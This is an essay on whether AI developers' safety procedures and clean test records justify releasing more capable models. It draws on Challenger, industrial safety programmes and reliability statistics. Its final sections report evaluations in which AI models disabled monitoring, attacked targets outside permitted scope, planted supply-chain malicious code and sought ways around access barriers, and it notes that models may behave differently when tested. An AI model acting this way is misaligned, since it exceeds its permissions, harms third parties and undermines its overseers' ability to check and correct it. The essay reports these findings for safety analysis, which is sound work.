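The people responsible for the Nimrod's safety case did careless work, but conscientious people can also approve something dangerous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened with the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching the next morning because the forecast was below freezing and they feared that rubber seals called O-rings would fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

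Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains the decision to launch by what she called the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions they regard the departure as normal. Engineers had found eroded O-rings after earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage look more like something the design could tolerate. Pressure to keep to the launch schedule also reversed the burden of proof, so those who wanted to stop *Challenger* had to show that the flight was unsafe.

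The shuttle's record was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Shuttles had completed 24 flights without losing a crew. Even if the flights had been alike and the O-rings had shown no damage, that record would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a nearly 12 per cent chance of disaster on each flight.

According to Vaughan, the managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe and reached that belief through NASA's ordinary procedures. An auditor who checked only whether NASA had held the right meetings would probably have been satisfied.

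### The same pattern at AI developers

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that frontier developers face the conditions that preceded the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Competition makes safety work look like delay. When a company releases a model that passed its tests and nothing goes wrong, staff gain confidence in both the model and the tests. Warnings may not reach the people who decide on a release, because safety and product teams work separately. Outside oversight is weak because developers write, apply and enforce their own policies.

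AI developers also lack a mature standard like NASA's, where people could notice when they were departing from it. If every company tests its models for two weeks before release, two weeks becomes normal whether or not it is long enough.

Barkett and colleagues claim that an organisation can fully comply with all its safety processes and still produce a catastrophe. *Challenger* makes this believable. The Nimrod is weaker support than it first appears, because the Ministry's team and QinetiQ only looked compliant. The team did not follow its own safety plan, and QinetiQ's approval broke the relevant regulations. The claim also leaves open how much protection the processes give. A hospital can follow every hygiene rule and still lose a patient to infection, even though the rules may save many others.

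Three disasters cannot show whether conditions such as deadline pressure and confidence from past success make disaster more likely. Barkett and colleagues chose these cases because investigators had documented them unusually well, and they say the cases show how the process works rather than how often it ends in failure. Testing whether the conditions raise the risk would also require studying organisations that had no disaster, most of which presumably face the same conditions. If the conditions are equally common in safe organisations, finding them at OpenAI or Anthropic does not help predict an accident.

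Three Mile Island raises a further doubt, because it is easy to fit a theory to an accident afterwards, and at least two theories fit this one. Perrow attributed the accident to the reactor's complexity and tight coupling. Barkett and colleagues emphasise the operators' habit of improvising around small faults. They consider the two explanations complementary, and they may be right.

Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their policies, but both could happen at a company that was learning under difficult conditions. AI developers also employ many people who study these dangers, and Barkett and colleagues think NASA and Boeing were less aware of the dangers in their own work. They reply that awareness does not help if the organisation stays the same, but admit this is hard to verify. According to the *International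 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there are few external assessments of whether developers comply with their safety frameworks, and how well those frameworks work is uncertain.

### Why a company cannot install a safety culture

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn against treating safety culture as a tool that a company can install to prevent disasters. On their account, culture consists of habits, shared meanings and relations of power. It affects whether a junior engineer can really stop a senior one, and a company can adopt the practices of high-reliability organisations without changing that.

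Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointed devil's advocates had limited effect when their dissent was not authentic or colleagues saw it as an exercise. To be effective, an official critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. OpenAI's September guidelines call for dissents that could have some influence, since they go to leaders who can veto a training run. But the people writing the dissents work for OpenAI, and the exercise could become routine after the first dozen runs.

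Kroll and colleagues are similarly cautious about documentation. Whether it reduces risk is an empirical question, and they think it helps only when teams use it to make decisions. Having many irrelevant documents can be worse than having none, because they can make the few relevant ones hard to find.

Their argument relies on past disasters, so it has the same selection problem as Barkett and colleagues'. Procedures adopted for show may also be more useful than the argument implies. Safety staff hired to impress regulators can still quote the company's published policy to a manager who wants to ignore it.

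### Safetywashing

Test scores can also win unjustified trust. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from the practice of presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. The researchers gave dozens of language models ordinary capability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and combined the results into one capability score for each model. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean that the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to score lower on safety.

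| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A developer could therefore raise many of those scores by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. The larger model might really be more truthful, but it would also tend to know more about weapons. A company that reported only the gain in truthfulness would mislead people, even if the gain was real. Ren and colleagues name public relations as one cause of safetywashing, along with researchers' reputations and the wish to win grants.

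Their figure of around half covers models and benchmarks from 2024 and earlier, and later evidence is more mixed. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of these, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test when accuracy on safe and unsafe records counted equally, but only 0.16 when the score was the share of safe records that a model correctly identified.

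They also found that a model could score well on R-Judge without distinguishing safe records from unsafe ones. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and the share of its warnings that are correct equals the fraction of records that are unsafe, *π*. Its score is therefore 2*π*/(1 + *π*), or 0.69 in R-Judge, where *π* is 0.527. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored below 0.69, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

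Another benchmark, AgentHarm, tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. It counts a failed attempt as safe, so an incompetent model can look well behaved. Of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, a small Llama model looked safest on AgentHarm but was the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. Wang and colleagues don't consider such disagreement a fault, since the benchmarks measure different things. But a company that can choose which results to publish can probably find a flattering one.

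Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81 per cent tested only predefined, known risks. In 79 per cent, the main result was a pass rate or similar measure, which usually ignores how serious each failure would be. Such scores still influence decisions about models before release and what customers buy, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026).

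### Signs that a procedure is working

A procedure that has stopped a profitable release is probably more than a show of safety. Kroll and colleagues ask what use a voluntary test is if leaders routinely release products that fail it. A procedure that has never stopped a release may still work, because staff may have fixed problems earlier, so outsiders should also look for changes made to a model because of a test result. A delay is weaker evidence if the company might have wanted it anyway, for instance because the model was not ready to sell.

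It also helps if the company decides beforehand what result will stop a release. Engineers who keep large online services running often agree an "error budget" with their managers. A service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time can fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up that allowance, the team postpones new features. Executives can often overrule this, but Kroll and colleagues explain that companies deliberately make it difficult to do so and require a review afterwards. The arrangement works partly because failures cost the company itself money. A catastrophe caused by AI might mostly harm other people, so a developer may need outside pressure to keep to a similar rule.

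Publishing bad results is another good sign. But if a series of models all tested just below a capability threshold, those results would deserve the same suspicion as the Gujarat auditors' pollution readings.

Evaluators can learn more by talking to engineers. If the people who run a model cannot name its main unresolved hazards, the safety case is probably having little effect on their work. At sign-off, reviewers should be able to say how many hazards remain open and why that is acceptable. QinetiQ could not have done this for the Nimrod.

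Changes to a developer's policies may help show whether it is learning or drifting. Barkett and colleagues expect a learning company to revise its rules after new safety findings, and a drifting one to loosen them after competitors' launches. *Silent Revision* (2026) sets out to measure the changes that developers did not disclose. Telling the two patterns apart would require many revisions, because a safety finding and a competitor's launch can easily fall in the same month.

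## Do firms with formal safety programmes have fewer accidents?

The Nimrod and *Challenger* disasters show that safety procedures can fail, but not how often they work. Researchers can learn that only by comparing organisations that run a safety programme with similar ones that don't. There are too few frontier developers for such a comparison, but researchers have studied factories, chemical plants, nuclear power stations and hospitals, where some programmes resemble what AI developers now do voluntarily.

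### Separating the programme from the firms that join it

Suppose factories with a safety certificate have 6 injuries a year per 1,000 workers and other factories have 9. The certificate may have prevented injuries. The difference may also reflect a selection effect, meaning that careful factories were more likely to apply for a certificate because they had less to change.

Selection can also make a useful programme look bad, because a firm in a dangerous business has more reason to adopt one to reassure its customers. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) analysed a survey of 5,147 Spanish firms. Firms certified to OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing safety at work, reported 13 per cent fewer minor accidents per employee than other firms but nearly 13 times as many fatal ones. Certification probably didn't cause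 the deaths, since it was more common in sectors with more accidents.

One remedy is to match each certified firm with an uncertified firm of similar size in the same industry. Researchers can also compare changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences. If injuries fell from 8 to 6 per 1,000 workers at certified factories and from 10 to 9 at similar uncertified ones, the final gap would be 3 injuries per 1,000 workers. But the gap was already 2 at the start, so the estimated effect is a reduction of only 1. This estimate is right only if both groups would have improved by the same amount without certification. It can mislead when firms seek certification after an unusually bad year, because their injury rates would probably have fallen anyway.

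### Certified workplaces

The British Standards Institution published the workplace safety standard OHSAS 18001 in 1999. A certified workplace had to have a system for finding and controlling hazards, and it paid an outside body to audit that system. The standard required workplaces to obey the law but set no maximum accident rate. ISO 45001 has since replaced it.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined matching with difference-in-differences to study American workplaces. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification to a safety management standard, and estimated that certification then cut injuries and illnesses by a further 20 per cent. BSI, which sells certificates, says the research "conclusively" proved the benefits of the standard. That overstates the evidence, because the study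 covered only roughly 300 certified sites, and those sites had chosen to apply.

The results from Denmark are less encouraging. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar ones. The certified workplaces had a 14 per cent lower risk of severe accidents, but they already had this advantage two years before certification, and the gap was almost the same three years after.

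Some Danish firms may have become safer while preparing for their first audit, in which case a comparison that begins at certification would miss the benefit. Dyreborg and colleagues could not distinguish this possibility from selection, in which firms that are already safer are more likely to seek certification. Denmark's relatively strict workplace regulation may also have left less room for certification to improve safety.

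Other studies also disagree. In *The consequences of ISO 45001*, Joo and Baek (2023) found no significant difference in injuries or deaths between matched Korean workplaces with and without the newer certificate. In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) found that safety improved at 211 American manufacturers after certification, and improved more where operations were complex and tightly coupled, the combination that worried Perrow. This is mildly hopeful for AI, although frontier models are harder to understand than most factories.

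The evidence for Canada's Certificate of Recognition programme is somewhat better. Firms must score at least 80 per cent in a safety audit to be certified. ConstructConnect, a construction news service, reports that injuries causing time off work fell by 28 per cent at certified firms in Ontario relative to similar firms. The estimates for British Columbia and Alberta are smaller, at 9 per cent in the same report and 12 to 14 per cent in the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019).

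Link2Build's *Measuring the ‘COR effect’* reports that firms that scored 96 per cent or more in the audit also had fewer injuries than those that barely passed. Six of the audit's 14 parts, including hazard assessment, inspections and training, accounted for most of the difference. An audit score can therefore reflect real differences in safety, even if much of what the audit covers has little bearing on injuries.

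In Alberta, a firm can save up to 20 per cent on its compensation insurance by keeping claims below a target, according to *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program*. This discount rewards firms for safety, but also for discouraging injured workers from claiming. The Ontario researchers also estimated a 20 per cent fall in high-impact injuries, which are presumably harder to hide.

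Most of these studies count common injuries such as cuts and falls, which may be a poor measure of the risk of a disaster. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The panel BP appointed to review its safety management found that the company had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a drop in offensive chatbot replies as evidence that a model would not help with a cyberattack.

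### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Its main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt. Nash, who studies such codes, finds them only in industries that citizens and governments distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

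The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution or accidents. A board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with ten years of records from 3,606 facilities. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. Members had higher relative emissions than non-members when the programme began. They then reduced them more slowly, although the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for lasting differences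 between firms.

King and Lenox concluded that the programme had attracted poor performers and helped them hide, because outsiders could not tell which members were making an effort. By the time of their study, published in 2000, the association had never expelled a company for failing to follow the codes. They also considered a more favourable explanation, that the programme pushed non-members to improve by drawing critics' attention to them.

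Responsible Care seems to have helped the industry's reputation anyway. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the industry set up the programme. Together with the emissions results, this fits the view that safety procedures can win trust without reducing risk.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers accidents rather than emissions. It counts explosions, leaks and other accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members had 1.59 of these a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members. But members' plants were also more hazardous, so the researchers looked for something that would lead a firm to join without otherwise affecting its accident rate.

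To estimate the effect of joining Responsible Care, the researchers used federal rules that already required some firms to cut hazardous air pollution. These firms could join at little extra cost because they had to do much of the work anyway. The rules cover only air pollution, so they should not directly affect whether a tank explodes. The researchers estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent.

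That estimate is hard to take at face value. It implies that members would otherwise have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, almost four times the rate at non-members. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* also put the rate members would have had for process accidents and accidents linked to breaches of the codes at 6.70. These are a subset of all accidents, so their rate cannot exceed the 4.31 for all accidents. Both results were significant only at the 10 per cent level.

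Simple matching gave a more plausible estimate of 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants, a fall of roughly 30 per cent. If it is right, Responsible Care reduced accidents but not pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a sensible explanation: preventing accidents saves a company money on insurance and legal claims, while cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment and brings in little. This explanation is less reassuring for AI, because a developer might bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe.

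From 2005 the association required members to have an outside body certify their safety management. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect of certification on the number or severity of accidents. Accidents may have been too rare for the study to detect a modest improvement. Still, the result is relevant to people who expect outside verification to make AI safer, because it suggests that having an auditor is not enough.

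### Peer inspection at nuclear power stations

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry, so each company had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers and operators from other companies. The team watches people work, checks equipment and documents, and rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO does not publish the ratings, but it tells the companies' chief executives how every plant did, and few executives want to explain a poor rating to their peers. The industry's own insurer requires INPO membership and charges plants with poor ratings more.

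INPO can also turn to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who wrote a 1994 book on INPO, called the Commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shared its assessments with the Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

Peer pressure sometimes worked slowly. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Commission closed it in 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty.

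Rees considered INPO highly successful. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the mid-1990s. The shutdown rate is a useful measure because a company can hardly hide a reactor shutdown from the regulator.

INPO may deserve much of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because every American nuclear operator joined and there are no non-members to compare with. The Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained another 15 years of experience running their reactors.

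### When members get lighter inspection

Some governments have inspected firms less as a reward for joining a safety programme. This is the closest parallel to letting a careful developer deploy more capable systems.

Since 2001, Denmark has let firms with certified health and safety systems skip the state's initial inspection. *Interaction between OHS regulation and OHS certification in Denmark* (Hendriksen, Jørgensen and Jørgensen, 2010) reports that these firms chose and paid their own certifiers, as the factories in Gujarat chose their pollution auditors, and that some switched certifiers to get an easier audit. Inspectors who visited certified firms after an accident sometimes found breaches serious enough to halt work. When the paper was published, the policy was almost ten years old and nobody had systematically evaluated it.

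The CPH Post news article *Danish companies with high accident rates avoiding workplace inspections* reports that certified firms avoided regular inspection even if they had many accidents. Peter Hasle, a researcher on the 2024 Danish study, called the policy problematic.

The policy could make sense even if certificates prevent no accidents, because inspectors have limited time and only need to know which firms are safer. The 14 per cent difference in severe accidents gives them some help. But a reward can change who applies for certificates, since careless firms have more to gain from avoiding inspectors. Similarly, if having a safety policy earned AI developers permission to deploy, every developer would write one, and regulators could no longer learn much from whether a developer had one.

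The American workplace safety agency, OSHA, has exempted members of its Voluntary Protection Programs from routine inspections since 1982. Members must pass an inspection to join and usually need below-average injury rates. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that OSHA had let some workplaces stay in the programme after fatal accidents and had not properly assessed whether the programme worked. In 2013 the Labor Department's inspector general found that 13 per cent of participants had above-average injury rates or citations for breaking safety rules.

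Performance Track, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran from 2000 to 2009, also offered members fewer routine inspections. The agency's inspector general examined 30 members in 2007 and found that only two had met all their promises to improve. Nash and the legal scholar Cary Coglianese later concluded that members differed from similar facilities more in their enthusiasm for public outreach than in their environmental performance.

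These reviews show that the agencies did too little to check on members. The reviewers did not estimate how safe members would have been without the programmes, so the reviews do not show that the programmes failed to make members safer. Most members of the Voluntary Protection Programs may well have deserved their exemption.

### Hospitals that copied high-reliability organisations

Hospitals have made the most direct attempt to copy high-reliability organisations. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a set of informal notes on the research, describes a hospital group that reported cutting its serious safety events to zero over nine years. A serious safety event is a departure from the normal standard of care that causes a patient more than minor, temporary harm.

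Hospital staff decided which cases met that definition. Employees reported unusual events, a specialist reviewed each report, and possible cases of harm went to the chief medical officer for investigation. Doctors had no formal training in reporting and usually told a nurse. A fall in the count could mean better care, fewer reports or a stricter reading of the definition. A hospital that has publicly set a target of zero has an incentive to read the definition strictly.

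Cincinnati Children's Hospital had a smaller but still large fall in serious safety events, from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 patient-days, within about four years of starting a programme of staff training and closer investigation of errors. Like the nine-year study, this study compared a hospital only with its own past, at a time when many hospitals were trying to reduce errors.

A British evaluation shows why comparison groups matter. The Safer Patients Initiative brought hospital-wide safety methods to volunteer hospitals in the 2000s, and researchers compared nine of them in England with nine similar hospitals outside the scheme. Care improved in many respects, but by about as much in both groups. Without the comparison hospitals, the scheme would have looked like a success. It differed from the American programmes, so its disappointing result does not refute theirs.

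The hospitals took years to change, even though they treated similar patients every week and could learn quickly from mistakes.

### The evidence side by side

The table gives the main studies and official reviews.

| Programme and source | Design | Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHSAS 18001, US: Viswanathan and colleagues | Matching and change over time | About 300 certified sites, 1995–2016 | Similar uncertified sites | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
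| OHSAS 18001, Denmark: Dyreborg and colleagues | Matching and follow-up | 805 certified workplaces, 2010–2018 | 12,297 uncertified workplaces | Severe accidents 14% lower before certification, no clear fall after |
| OHSAS 18001, Spain: Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues | One survey | 1,898 certified firms | 3,249 uncertified firms | Fewer minor accidents, more deaths |
| Certificate of Recognition, Ontario: ConstructConnect | Matching and change over time | 346 certified firms, 2012–2019 | 310 similar firms | 28% fewer injuries causing time off |
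| Responsible Care, emissions: King and Lenox | Change over time | 3,606 facilities, 1987–1996 | Non-members | Members improved no faster, perhaps more slowly |
| Responsible Care, accidents: Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Corrected for selection in two ways | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Non-members | 0.66 or 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants |
| Responsible Care, outside certification: Li and colleagues | Change over time | 1,136 facilities, 1996–2010 | Non-members | No significant effect |
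| INPO | Before and after | All US nuclear plants | None | Emergency shutdowns down from about seven a year to one |
| Voluntary Protection Programs: inspector general | Review of records | Programme participants | Industry averages and legal standards | 13% above average or cited |
| Performance Track: inspector general | Review of records | 30 members | Members' own promises | Two kept them all |
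| Cincinnati Children's Hospital | Before and after | One hospital | Its own past | Serious safety events down by two-thirds |
| Safer Patients Initiative | Before and after, with controls | Nine hospitals | Nine similar hospitals | Little or no extra improvement |

None of these studies assigned organisations to a programme at random. The better ones suggest that a formal programme can reduce accidents by perhaps a fifth or a quarter, and that some programmes have no measurable effect. A reduction of that size is worth having, but it would rarely justify permission to deploy a much more dangerous system, because cutting the chance of harm by a fifth would not offset a tenfold increase in the possible harm.

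### Inspection, penalties and AI developers

Andrew King, who co-wrote the emissions study, later described what successful programmes have in common. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, they can discipline members through outside pressure or the threat of regulation, check compliance impartially, and give members a place to negotiate new rules.

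INPO fits this description well, but the other evidence fits it less well. Responsible Care may have reduced accidents before it had any outside checks, and adding them made no measurable difference. Danish firms had outside auditors too. A better explanation may be that programmes work when accidents or bad ratings cost the firm money. INPO and the Alberta programme affect what members pay for insurance, and chemical companies lose money when their plants explode. With so few programmes to compare, this is only a reasonable guess.

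AI developers undergo some inspection of the kind INPO does, and METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, whereas INPO keeps its ratings private. But each developer chooses its evaluators, and boards and insurers have no common rating for comparing companies. Nuclear operators also send engineers to inspect each other's reactors, while rival AI developers don't do this for each other's training runs.

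Competition between AI developers would make that difficult. Rees thought it helped INPO that government regulation limited economic competition between its members, so an engineer who found a better procedure at another plant could bring it back to their own. An engineer visiting OpenAI or Anthropic might bring the method behind that company's next model back to a competitor.

The penalties for AI developers are even weaker. An electricity company that left INPO would put its insurance at risk, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close its plant. A developer that ended its arrangement with an evaluator would be embarrassed and might lose some customers. The European Union can fine developers that break its rules on general-purpose models. The US government showed that it could restrict a released model when it imposed controls on Fable 5, but a developer could not have known beforehand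 which safety practices would prevent such controls.

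## How much does a safe record say about a more capable successor?

A developer that has run one model for months without a serious accident will cite that record when it wants to release the next. The FAA accepted similar evidence when it let twin-engine airliners fly farther from an airport after their type of engine had run reliably for enough hours. But the airliners kept the same type of engine after the FAA gave permission, whereas a new AI model differs from the old one, sometimes in ways its developer discovers only later.

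### What a clean record shows about an unchanged system

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing at each task, and the tasks are independent. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does so, we can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of *p* that would have made this less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value we can't rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small, so this highest value is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

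To show that a model causes at most one serious failure per million tasks, a developer needs about three million tasks without a serious failure. If one occurs, the developer needs about 4.7 million tasks in total.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

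AI models have an advantage here because a popular chatbot handles far more than three million requests a day. But it is hard to make sure that the tasks are free of safety failures and representative. People notice a death on the road, but somebody has to check whether an AI agent quietly did something it shouldn't have. A million requests for recipes also provide very little evidence about how a model would manage a company's servers.

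OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more relevant set of tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the release, it had each model carry out the next step in 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work with AI agents, while another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. It flagged none in the most severe category, misbehaviour that is part of a broader plan.

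By the rule of three, finding no cases in 54,218 tasks is consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 18,000. At that rate, there would be about 55 cases a day if staff and customers gave Astra a million such tasks daily. The true rate may be far lower, but the simulation cannot establish that.

### Failure rates too low to test

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that testing cannot establish failure rates as low as aviation's requirement of one in a billion per hour. They reasoned that a record without failures supports predictions only for about as long as the record itself covers.

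Suppose we know nothing beforehand about the failure rate *λ* and treat every value as equally plausible. After *n* hours without a failure, the weight on each value is proportional to e^(−*λn*). Averaging the chance of *m* more failure-free hours, e^(−*λm*), over those weights gives *n*/(*n* + *m*). The chance of another *n* failure-free hours is 50 per cent, and the chance of another 10*n* is 1 in 11.

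A system would need to run for a billion hours without failure before engineers could give it even odds of running for another billion without failure. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) put this at around 115,000 years of testing, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from good engineering practice and from models of a system's structure, but thought that combining all the evidence would help and still not be enough.

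Regulators nevertheless certify airliners, because engineers have examined the design beforehand and have reasons to think it contains no dangerous fault. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and others later helped to develop, combines that confidence with a test record. The engineers state a probability *θ* that the system has no such fault. They don't have to estimate how often a faulty system would fail, because the method assumes the failure rate that gives the worst forecast.

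If *x* is the chance that a faulty system would have passed the test, the chance that a system that passed will then run without failure for ten times as many hours is (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)*x*¹¹)/(*θ* + (1 − *θ*)*x*). The table gives the lowest possible value of this chance.

| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Guaranteed chance of ten times as many clean hours |
|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
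| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 16% |

Most of the assurance in each row comes from the prior confidence, and the test record adds a few points. Bloomfield and Rushby use a prior confidence of 95 per cent in their example, but they think nobody currently understands AI systems well enough to justify such confidence. An AI developer presumably belongs much lower in the table.

### What has to stay the same

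All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the past. A safety record applies to a new model only if the design, the use, the environment and the system's response to being tested stay the same in every way that matters.

| What must stay the same | What tends to change with a new model |
|---|---|
| Design | The training data, the rewards and the size of the model, and so the behaviour it learns |
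| Use | Customers give it longer and riskier tasks because it can do them |
| Environment | It gets new tools and permissions, runs in more copies and meets attackers who have practised on earlier models |
| Response to testing | It recognises more tests, and may behave differently in them |

The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself because, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain, software is only safe or unsafe as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. A good successor to an AI model is bound to be used differently from the old one, since people pay for a more capable model to do things the old one couldn't. The old model's safety record doesn't cover those things.

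A calculation shows how quickly the record loses its value. Suppose the old model fails once per million tasks. There is a chance *c* that the successor differs in some way that matters, in which case it fails 1,000 times per million. The successor's expected number of failures per million tasks is (1 − *c*) × 1 + *c* × 1,000.

| Chance of a relevant change | Expected failures per million tasks |
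|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 50% | 501 |

At a 10 per cent chance of a relevant change, an old model that was ten times as safe would barely reduce the successor's expected failures, from 100.9 to 100.1 per million. Evidence about the successor would help far more. If it completes 3,000 representative tasks without failing, the chance that it is the dangerous kind drops from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, because a dangerous model would do that only about 5 per cent of the time. Expected failures then drop to between 6 and 7 per million.

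A developer might answer that the record belongs to the company, which has shown that it knows how to make models safe. That is a better argument, but each release then counts as a single trial, and there have been few releases. After five releases without a disaster, the chance of disaster at each release could be as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After ten, it could be 26 per cent. Millions of tasks on each model do not change these figures, which already favour the developer by assuming that every release was equally difficult. But counting releases ignores how the company dealt with small failures, which may be the more useful part of its history.

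### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared how three successive OpenAI models behaved in very hard simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. AISI wanted to know whether the models would attack targets outside the exercise, as models had recently done to real open-source software projects. In an incident during its own testing earlier in the year, AISI had found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

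Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Three hundred clean runs would have put GPT-5.5's rate below 1 per cent, but anyone who expected the same rate from the later models would have badly underestimated how often they would carry out such attacks.

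The exact rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because it depends heavily on the test conditions. The tests were simulated, and Astra ran without the classifiers that normally block such behaviour. OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure from AISI's earlier testing, 60 of 499 runs, and only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The difference between the models is more informative, and AISI made it the headline finding when it published the results on 28 September.

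In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra respected limits more often than Sol did. One test gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting target outside the permitted area. At its highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4 per cent of runs, whereas Astra never attacked it. (OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48 per cent for Sol on what appears to be the same test.) In another test, the models met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent.

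These findings are compatible. OpenAI wrote the first test after the Hugging Face incident, when it knew what kind of failure to look for, and it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in training. A successor can improve on the failures its developer knows about while getting worse in other ways. OpenAI cautions that Astra's zero does not show that the model would respect every boundary in real use. AISI considers past incidents a valuable guide to testing, but says finding new kinds of failure remains an urgent open problem.

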